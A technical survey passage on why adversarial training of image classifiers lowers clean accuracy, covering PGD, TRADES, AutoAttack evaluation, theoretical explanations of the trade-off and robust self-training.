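# Reducing the clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training: self-training, interpolation and per-image perturbation budgets

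## What adversarial training is and what it costs in clean accuracy

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to resist small, malicious changes to their inputs. An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Standard training, on unmodified pictures, produces classifiers that are accurate on new pictures of the same kind, but an attacker can usually make them give a wrong answer by shifting each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Adversarial training makes these attacks much less successful, but the resulting networks make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Since 2019, much research has tried to reduce this loss of accuracy, for instance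 with extra training images, averages of pairs of images, or a weaker attack on some training images than on others.

Most of this research uses three public datasets of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, divided into ten classes. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has perturbed them, and is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the size of the change allowed.

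That size is the perturbation budget, written ε. In the most common setting, called ℓ∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Researchers usually rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each red, green and blue value by up to eight levels. The usual ImageNet budget is 4/255. A less common setting, called ℓ2, limits the overall length of the change instead. In both settings, the attacker knows the network completely.

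Undefended networks fail at budgets well below these limits. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) used standard training on CIFAR-10 for a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with wide layers that many robustness papers use. It classified 95.4% of clean test images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 50.4% with a budget of 1/255, 5.4% at 2/255 and zero at 4/255.

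### Training against an attacker

The usual form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Standard training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label y of an image x. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

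$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ, within the budget, that most increases the loss on this image. The outer problem is to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one simple step:

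$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

With a budget of 8, the attack can change a pixel value of 100, on the scale from 0 to 255, to anything from 92 to 108. It starts at a random point in that range, say 105, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the value. If the gradient is positive, raising the value raises the loss, so the attack adds the step size α, here 2, to reach 107. Another step in the same direction would give 109, which is outside the budget, so the projection Π brings it back to 108. The attack updates all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image this way at the same time. After the last step, the training program pairs the perturbed image with its original label and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. The next time the image comes up, the attack starts over against the updated network.

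Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, so each weight update required seven extra gradient computations. The method has changed little since. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten steps of size 2/255 within a perturbation budget of 8/255.

A few such steps might not come close to the worst case, because the loss has many separate local peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks they found were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. A much higher peak could still exist, but the results suggest that gradient-based attacks will rarely find one.

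The main variant is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the robust error in two. A model can fail on an image under attack because it already gets the clean image wrong (natural error), or because it gets the clean image right but a permitted perturbation changes the prediction (boundary error). TRADES has a term for each:

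$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the network's vector of class probabilities and D measures how far apart two such vectors are, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises predictions that change under perturbation, and doesn't use the label. The weight β balances the two terms. When β is zero, the formula reduces to standard training, while a large β favours stable predictions over correct ones. In Hou and Liu's tests of a smaller network, ResNet-18, raising β from 0.2 to 2 cut clean accuracy from 91.5% to 81.9% and raised robust accuracy from 3.3% to 41.5% (20-step PGD, or PGD-20, at 8/255). *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes a schedule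 that keeps β small early in training, to favour accuracy, and raises it later.

### Measuring robustness

Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for any network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. A stronger attack might have succeeded on some of those images, so the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 56.1% against a single large gradient step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty, all at 8/255.

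Those differences are modest. Much larger errors come from gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how easily this can happen. Let z be the network's raw scores and p the probabilities computed from them. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

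$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Multiplying all the scores by a large constant keeps their order, so every prediction stays the same and the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the others round to 0, so every term in the gradient becomes zero and PGD has no direction to follow. In one study, a published CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. A cross-entropy attack reduced it only to 79.7%, which looks like near-perfect robustness, but a fuller set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

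That fuller set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run without any tuning by the user. It consists of four attacks:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls, since PGD with a fixed step size tends to get stuck;
- the same algorithm on a different loss, a ratio of differences between scores, which doesn't change when someone rescales the scores;
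- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead tries random changes to square patches of the image, with up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robustly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight.

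Their results are especially relevant to claims that a model can be made robust with little loss of clean accuracy. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models they tested at 8/255, six had a clean accuracy above 90%. Under AutoAttack, all six had a robust accuracy at least 15 points lower than reported. The most robust of the six reached 36.5%, less than the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' plain adversarially trained model. So in 2020, developers had poorly tested most of the models that seemed to avoid the trade-off.

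*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as the common test. The leaderboard fixes the perturbation budgets (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 for ImageNet, plus an ℓ2 track) and marks models that used extra training data. It excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation loop on each input, because these often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. Some excluded defences may be sound, but there is no standard test yet that can confirm it.

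AutoAttack can still overestimate robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a model whose reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and then to 7.4% when they ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once. The sign of the overestimate was that Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had beaten the gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack now prints a warning when this happens, and the leaderboard also lists any lower figure found by a stronger attack.

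### The size of the cost

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) list a clean accuracy of 95.2% for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training at 8/255. Robust accuracy against a PGD attack at 8/255 rises from 0.8% to 45.8%. TRADES has lower clean accuracy, at 84.0%, but higher robust accuracy, at 55.4%. The figures for plain adversarial training match those Mądry and colleagues measured on a very similar wide network. Hou and Liu more recently used one recipe for both kinds of training and found a slightly larger drop in clean accuracy, from 95.4% to 86.4%.

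Results from one architecture on one dataset don't show how general this is, and robustness papers seldom report the clean accuracy of the same network without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models with undefended ones. The size of the gap depends on the comparison, so Bunzel uses several reference points. Some come from the Papers with Code leaderboards for undefended classifiers: the best entry, the median entry and the median of the top ten, each with and without models that used extra data. Another is the best undefended model up to the year in which the robust model appeared. The last is an undefended model of the same architecture, which gives the fairest measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself because it excludes any loss from using an older network.

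| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to median undefended model | Gap to same architecture | Same, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
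| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

*Gaps are means, in percentage points of clean accuracy.*

The gap in clean accuracy is almost the same whether robust models are compared with the best undefended model of the same year or the best overall, because the undefended records on these datasets are several years old. Only two robust models have higher clean accuracy than their architecture's baseline, both by less than half a point.

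A weakness of the architecture comparison is that about half of the matches (94 of 184) are proxies. In these cases, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an undefended network of the same architecture and used a related one instead. Every ImageNet match is exact, so the 8.5-point loss there is fairly solid. On CIFAR-10 the proxies make little difference. If anything, they understate the loss in accuracy, because the large WideResNet-70-16 gets a baseline of 95.3% from a smaller related network, below the 96.0% that Bunzel uses for the WideResNet-28-10.

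Bunzel's CIFAR-100 comparison seems to use a CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with a clean accuracy of 75.13%, at 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. VanillaBench uses exactly that number for the same proxy on CIFAR-10, but gives a far lower 80.75% for an undefended WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. If this is a mistake, the mean of 17.5 points is too high, and the 14.0 points from exact matches is a better estimate, though it is based on only ten models.

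The baselines also come from published papers and public code, and were not retrained under a common recipe. About a quarter of the CIFAR models used extra data, which their baselines may not have had. The newest robust model dates from 2024. Some figure captions contradict the tables, which are more reliable. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, but their mean in the tables is 87.5%. Despite these limits, a loss of roughly eight points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and more on CIFAR-100, seems a reasonable summary of these models. Researchers still dispute what causes it.

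### The trade-off curve

A remedy for this cost has to do more than raise clean accuracy, because there is already an easy way to do that: train against a weaker attacker. Hou and Liu trained the same WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with five different budgets. When the test attack is PGD-20 at 8/255 in every case, the results are:

| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (PGD-20) |
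|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 94.7% | 14.1% |
| 2/255 | 93.2% | 28.3% |
| 4/255 | 90.9% | 39.8% |
| 8/255 | 86.4% | 45.1% |

These pairs form a trade-off curve, the set of clean and robust accuracies that an existing method reaches as one setting varies. Halving the training budget from 8/255 to 4/255 recovers 4.5 points of clean accuracy, half of the total loss, but lowers robust accuracy by 5.3 points. Halving it again recovers only 2.3 points of clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy by 11.5.

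Other experiments also show that the budget strongly affects clean accuracy. For a smaller WideResNet, Raghunathan and colleagues found 94.6% with standard training, 94.2% with adversarial training at 1/255 and 92.7% at 2/255. For larger budgets, *SORA* (2026), a paper on more efficient adversarial training, reports a fall from 87.9% at a training budget of 4/255 to 67.7% at 16/255.

To improve on this curve, a remedy must have higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training has when ε is adjusted to give the same clean accuracy. Suppose that a new method reaches 90% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy on this network. It gains 3.6 points of clean accuracy over plain adversarial training at 8/255 and loses some robustness. But a straight line between the last two rows of the table passes through about 41% robust accuracy at 90% clean accuracy, so plain adversarial training with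 a budget a little above 4/255 could do at least as well.

TRADES itself may not always meet this demanding standard. Hou and Liu cite *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), by Gowal and colleagues, as finding that plain adversarial training can match the trade-offs of such methods just by adjusting its budget. In Hou and Liu's own ResNet-18 runs, plain adversarial training at 8/255 had higher clean accuracy (84.1%) and robust accuracy (43.1%) than TRADES with a penalty weight of 2. In the figures that Raghunathan and colleagues list, however, TRADES is about ten points ahead on robust accuracy. The network and training recipe can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

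A fair test therefore needs a curve measured with the same architecture, training recipe and attack. The robust accuracies in the table come from PGD-20 and would be somewhat lower under AutoAttack, so a new method's AutoAttack result shouldn't be compared with them. Extra training images can also shift the whole curve, so a method that uses them should be compared with plain adversarial training on the same images before the gain is attributed to the method.

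## Why robustness costs accuracy: the competing explanations

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training must reduce clean accuracy. Some think the trade-off is inherent in the data, because an attacker can easily change some of the patterns that make a classifier accurate. Others think a classifier with both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy exists, but that current models are too simple to represent it or that training can't find it with the available images. These views lead to different remedies and to different expectations about the effect of extra training images.

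### Features that an attacker can overwhelm

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that the conflict is unavoidable. It uses an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, x₁, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

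Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its noise is over thirty times its signal. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses x₁, which is right 95% of the time.

An attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class. Their average then has mean −0.03y, and its sign is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same budget can't change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time under attack.

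Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the two advantages. If p is the probability that x₁ matches the label, any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy against this attacker of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. This is because an attacked input from class +1 can be statistically identical to an untouched input from class −1 whose x₁ is wrong. Such attacked inputs are 19 times as common as the untouched ones (95% against 5%), so a classifier that gets the untouched ones right loses 19 times as much robust accuracy as it gains in clean accuracy. The limit holds for every classifier, including any combination of a standard and a robust one, regardless of the amount of training data.

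Tsipras and colleagues tested whether real data behave this way by training linear classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Standard training gave some weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to features below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated features also produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker features raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

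Even if a classifier can be both accurate and robust, current networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when training makes those features unusable. A common argument that such a classifier must exist is that people recognise images accurately and aren't misled by tiny changes to the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. People also misread some perturbed images, as the section on generated images describes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, July 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, still lists it as an open question whether robust training can avoid losing accuracy.

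### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, accepts the argument from human vision and looks for the cause in the classifiers instead. In one example, each of n features is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. Adding up the features gives a linear classifier whose error shrinks exponentially as n grows. With 100,000 features, the sum typically favors the correct label by 2,000, give or take 300, but an attacker who can change each feature by ½ can move the sum by 50,000.

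Every linear classifier is wrong on at least some fixed share of attacked inputs, however many features there are. A slightly more complex classifier avoids this by rounding the features to +1 or −1 before adding them, which removes the perturbation. Its accuracy under attack is therefore the same as its clean accuracy.

Nakkiran also derived a trade-off for linear classifiers that add up a chosen subset of the features:

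$$\text{error under attack} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

Here γ is a constant that doesn't depend on n. Using more features reduces the clean error but gives the attacker more to change, so as the clean error approaches zero, the error under attack approaches 100%. This resembles the trade-off researchers see in practice, but in Nakkiran's example it comes entirely from the restriction to linear classifiers.

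Rounding takes little computation, but it works only because the features are binary. In another of Nakkiran's examples, robust classification needs exponentially more computation than standard classification. The input is a string of random bits plus one number that faintly encodes the label, and the label is a function of the bits that is extremely hard to compute. A standard classifier can read the label from the number. An attacker can erase that information, so a robust classifier has to compute the hard function.

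Image networks may not be too simple in this sense. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) point out that their adversarially trained network classified 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, both clean and under attack. Its eight-point loss of clean accuracy appeared only on new images. This rules out the simplest version of Nakkiran's explanation, in which the network can't fit the training data robustly. The network could still be too simple to be robust on new images, since fitting 50,000 training images and their perturbed versions may be much easier than representing a classifier that is robust on all images.

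Adversarial training can also fail to find a robust classifier when one exists. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested adversarial training on artificial data with both simple and more complex features. When the perturbation budget was small enough for the simple features to suffice, the networks relied on those alone. With a larger budget, a fully robust classifier had to use both kinds, and the adversarially trained networks had clean and robust accuracies of 50%, no better than guessing.

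### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether the classes in real datasets are too close together for a robust classifier to separate them. For each training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance was 0.212, or about 54 levels out of 255, and the smallest distance between a test image and a differently labelled training image was 0.220. At the usual budget of eight levels, the permitted perturbations of two images can overlap only if the images are within 16 levels of each other. The classes were also far enough apart in MNIST, in a dataset of house-number photographs and in a subset of ImageNet, except for a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

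They then proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier with perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy up to a budget of r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An unmodified image is at least 2r from every other class, so a perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, and the prediction can't change. The proof doesn't apply to the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, whose classes overlap because normal distributions extend indefinitely. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on image datasets isn't inherent.

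The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. Two unrelated photographs will almost always differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values, whatever they show, so the classes would probably be far apart on this measure even if many labels made no sense. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, but building the classifier in the proof requires knowing every image each class could contain.

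An algorithm also can't necessarily learn a robust classifier just because one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows this with a theorem called No Free Robustness, which covers a family of problems in which the sign of one coordinate gives the label. Every problem in the family has a perfectly robust classifier, and an algorithm can always learn a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy, but this doesn't guarantee that it can learn a robust one.

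Yang and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in training. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images, a gap of 16.3 points, compared with 6.2 after standard training. The gap in robust accuracy (PGD-10 at 8/255) was 49.9 points. To narrow these gaps, they tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting. With TRADES at β = 3, dropout raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points to 86.4% and robust accuracy by 2.4 points to 49.0%. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. Dropout closed less than half of the gap to the 93.8% clean accuracy of standard training.

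### Too little training data

Raghunathan et al. (2020) show that adversarial training can increase errors on clean inputs even when the learner can represent a perfect model and every training label is correct. They prove this for noiseless linear regression, where each input is a vector x with target y = xᵀθ*, and θ* is the true parameter vector. There are fewer training points than dimensions, so many parameter vectors fit the training data exactly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. This choice stands in for how large networks tend to settle on one of the many solutions that fit their training data.

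The standard estimator fits only the original data. The augmented estimator, which stands in for adversarial training, also fits extra points with correct targets. If X and y hold the original inputs and targets, and X′ and y′ hold the extra ones, then:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{std}} = \text{the shortest } \theta \text{ with } X\theta = y$$

$$\hat\theta_{\text{aug}} = \text{the shortest } \theta \text{ with } X\theta = y \text{ and } X'\theta = y'$$

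The standard error is the average squared error on new, unperturbed inputs:

$$L_{\text{std}}(\theta) = (\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$$

The matrix Σ describes how large the inputs typically are in each direction. A mistake in θ increases the prediction error more in directions where the inputs are large.

In a three-dimensional example, θ* = (1, 0, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 9, 1). The only training point is (0, 0, 1), and its target is 1. This fixes the third component of θ at 1 and leaves the other two free, so the smallest-norm solution is (0, 0, 1). It differs from θ* only in the first component, by 1, so its standard error is 1 × 1² = 1.

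We now add the point (1, 1, 0). Its true target is also 1, so it is a consistent perturbation of the training point (one that doesn't change the correct answer). The standard estimator predicts 0 there, so it isn't robust. To fit the extra point, the first two components of θ must sum to 1, and the norm is smallest when they are equal. The augmented estimator is therefore (½, ½, 1), which is wrong by ½ in each of the first two components. Its standard error is 1 × ¼ + 9 × ¼ = 2.5.

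The extra point was correctly labelled, but it fixed only the sum of two components. The preference for a small norm then put half of that sum into a component that should be zero, where errors count nine times as much. With this θ*, the extra point increases the error whenever the second diagonal entry of Σ is more than three times the first.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the change in error for any set of original and extra points. If E_std and E_aug are the standard errors of the standard and the augmented estimator, then:

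$$E_{\text{std}} - E_{\text{aug}} = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

Here v = Π_std^⊥ Π_aug θ* is the part of θ* that the extra data newly determine, and w = Π_aug^⊥ θ* is the part that remains undetermined. Π_aug projects onto the directions that the original and extra data together cover, Π_std^⊥ projects onto the directions that the original data do not cover, and Π_aug^⊥ projects onto the directions that the combined data do not cover.

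In the example, v = (½, ½, 0) and w = (½, −½, 0). The term vᵀΣv, which represents the benefit of learning v and can never be negative, is 2.5. The term 2wᵀΣv is −4. It is negative because v and w had cancelled out in the second component, where the standard estimator was exactly right, and learning v but not w leaves w's −½ uncancelled. The two terms sum to −1.5, which matches the rise in error from 1 to 2.5.

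Raghunathan and colleagues list three conditions, each of which is enough to guarantee that extra data won't increase the standard error:

- Σ is the identity matrix, so mistakes cost the same in every direction. In the example, the error would then fall from 1 to 0.5.
- The original and extra data together span the whole space, so w is zero. Adding (1, 0, 0) as a further point would recover θ* exactly.
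- There is a single extra point, and it is an eigenvector of Σ. In the example, (1, 0, 0) alone would reduce the error to zero, and (0, 1, 0) would leave it at 1.

The points (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are far apart, so the example doesn't realistically represent a small change to an image. The 2019 paper has an example with small perturbations. Its true function is a staircase that is flat around each whole number. Most inputs are exact whole numbers, and at those points the staircase coincides with a straight line. From a few examples, standard training learns the line and does well on most new inputs. Robust training also has to keep the prediction constant around each training point, which produces steps that fit those points but generalise badly elsewhere. The robust model is clearly worse than the standard one with 40 training examples, but slightly better with 25,000.

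When Raghunathan and colleagues made the true function flat, robust training helped at every sample size. So in this example, robust training lowers clean accuracy because the robust solution is more complex than the one standard training finds. Real networks aren't minimum-norm linear models, so the theory can't prove that the same thing happens on CIFAR-10. But it shows that neither conflicting features nor a lack of capacity is necessary for a trade-off. It also suggests reducing the trade-off by using unlabelled inputs to learn which directions matter, which is the basis of robust self-training.

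### Settings where more data hurts

More data doesn't always help, even in simple models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies a linear classifier with a limit on the size of each weight. The features of its two classes follow normal distributions with means +μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. For each feature, the learner computes u, the average of the feature multiplied by the label. If u is larger than the budget ε, the feature correctly gets a positive weight. If u is positive but smaller than ε, the attacker can make this average negative, so the robust solution gives the feature a negative weight.

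More data brings u closer to μ, so if ε is larger than μ, the formula becomes more and more certain to give the wrong sign. With one feature, μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.5, it gives the correct sign 60% of the time from a single training example, because u is so noisy that it often lands outside the harmful range. From 100 examples, it gives the correct sign only 0.6% of the time.

Min and colleagues found that the effect of more training data on clean loss depends on the attacker's strength ε relative to the signal μ. With a weak attacker, the loss falls steadily as the training set grows. With an attacker slightly weaker than μ, the loss falls, rises and then falls again, and the rising stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ. Once ε reaches μ, the loss eventually rises with every added example. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies the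 gap in clean loss between the robust and the standard model in the same setting. The gap first grows and later shrinks to zero if ε is below μ, but it grows at every sample size if ε is above μ.

These results depend on the attacker's strength relative to the signal, and it is hard to say where CIFAR-10 falls. Measurements by Yang and colleagues indicate that an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't turn one image into another from a different class. The same attacker might still overwhelm many weak features individually. Both papers' experiments simulate simple models, with no images or neural networks. In a simulated support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, more data already hurt at a budget of 0.7, below the signal of 1. The threshold for more complex models could therefore be lower than the theory suggests.

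### Classifiers with no restrictions

If simple classifiers cause the trade-off, it should become small when any classifier is allowed. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study this case for two classes in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. They compare the decision boundary of the Bayes classifier, which picks the more likely class at every point and so makes the fewest mistakes on clean inputs, with that of the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes under attack. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, which makes ε^(1/(d+2)) almost 1 for any realistic budget ε,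 so the earlier bound was useless for images.

The new bound supports Nakkiran's view that flexible classifiers can be robust without moving far from the most accurate boundary. But it measures geometric distance, not error rate, and a small shift could change the error rate a lot if many images lie near the boundary. The bound's constant also typically grows with the number of dimensions. The paper describes the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, although their theorem covers all classifiers. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' problem takes only two values and so doesn't meet the new theorem's smoothness conditions.

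For finite training sets, Morris and colleagues' theorem requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension d, at least about ε^(−1.5d). Ignoring constants, this number has nearly 7,000 digits for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They also assume that both classes can occur everywhere in the region they study, whereas Yang and colleagues describe cleanly separated classes. The theorem therefore gives little guidance on how many images a real network needs.

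### What the explanations predict about extra data

| Proposed cause | Implied remedy | Expected effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate but fragile features | A smaller budget, or acceptance of the cost | The cost remains even with unlimited data |
| Classifiers that are too simple | Larger or different models | Little effect unless the model also changes |
| Training methods that generalise badly | Better regularisation, architectures and optimisation | The cost should shrink, since overfitting usually does |
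| Too few examples to determine the robust solution | More data, with or without labels | The cost shrinks and eventually disappears |
| An attacker stronger than the signal | A smaller budget | The cost grows |

Experiments on training sets of different sizes give mixed support to the competing explanations. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the robust models became less accurate than the standard ones. A permanent conflict between robustness and accuracy would produce this pattern, since a small training set hides the value of the fragile features.

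Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10 in both their 2019 and 2020 papers, where the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. On MNIST, their adversarially trained model was more accurate than the standard one with small training sets, and the two converged to the same low error with more data. They attribute the difference from the earlier MNIST result to better network initialisation.

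The CIFAR-10 trend favours the finite-data explanation, but it was measured with at most the dataset's 50,000 labelled training images. Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolate from it to predict that the loss in clean accuracy would disappear with enough data. The loss could also level off above zero, as it would if standard networks get some of their accuracy from features that an attacker can always overwhelm.

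## Robust self-training with unlabelled images

If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the training set is too small, more images should shrink the drop. Labelled images are expensive because people have to label them, but anyone can download unlabelled ones in bulk. Two groups independently proposed using a standard model to label these images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, called their method robust self-training (RST). Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, called a very similar method unsupervised adversarial training.

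Both groups mainly wanted higher robust accuracy, while Raghunathan and colleagues looked more closely at clean accuracy in 2020. These older experiments used PGD and similar attacks, and AutoAttack would probably give lower robust accuracies.

### The algorithm

RST has three steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled images with standard training.
2. Run this model on every unlabelled image and record the predicted class as a pseudo-label.
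3. Train a new model adversarially on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together.

Raghunathan and colleagues write the loss for the third step as a weighted sum of four parts:

$$a_1 L_{\text{clean}}^{\text{lab}} + a_2 L_{\text{robust}}^{\text{lab}} + a_3 L_{\text{clean}}^{\text{pseudo}} + a_4 L_{\text{robust}}^{\text{pseudo}}$$

The clean terms measure the new model's loss on the unmodified images, and the robust terms measure its worst loss within the perturbation budget. The first two terms use the labelled images with their true labels, and the last two use the unlabelled images with their pseudo-labels. Setting a₂ and a₄ to zero gives ordinary self-training, with no defence. Setting a₃ and a₄ to zero gives adversarial training on the labelled images alone.

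In their main experiment with PGD training, Raghunathan and colleagues gave clean and perturbed labelled images weights of 0.05 each, and clean and perturbed pseudo-labelled images weights of 0.45 each. RST also works with TRADES, whose penalty for unstable predictions replaces the robust terms.

The pseudo-labels come from a standard model because it only has to label unmodified images, so only its clean accuracy matters. Carmon and colleagues used a standard model with 96.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. If its error rate were the same on 500,000 new images, it would mislabel 20,000 of them. An adversarially trained model with 87% clean accuracy would mislabel 65,000, and the final model would train on those incorrect labels.

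### Why the extra images need no labels

The theory behind RST starts from a result by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and found that its accuracy under attack was about 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. To study this gap, they used an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d features and is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every feature.

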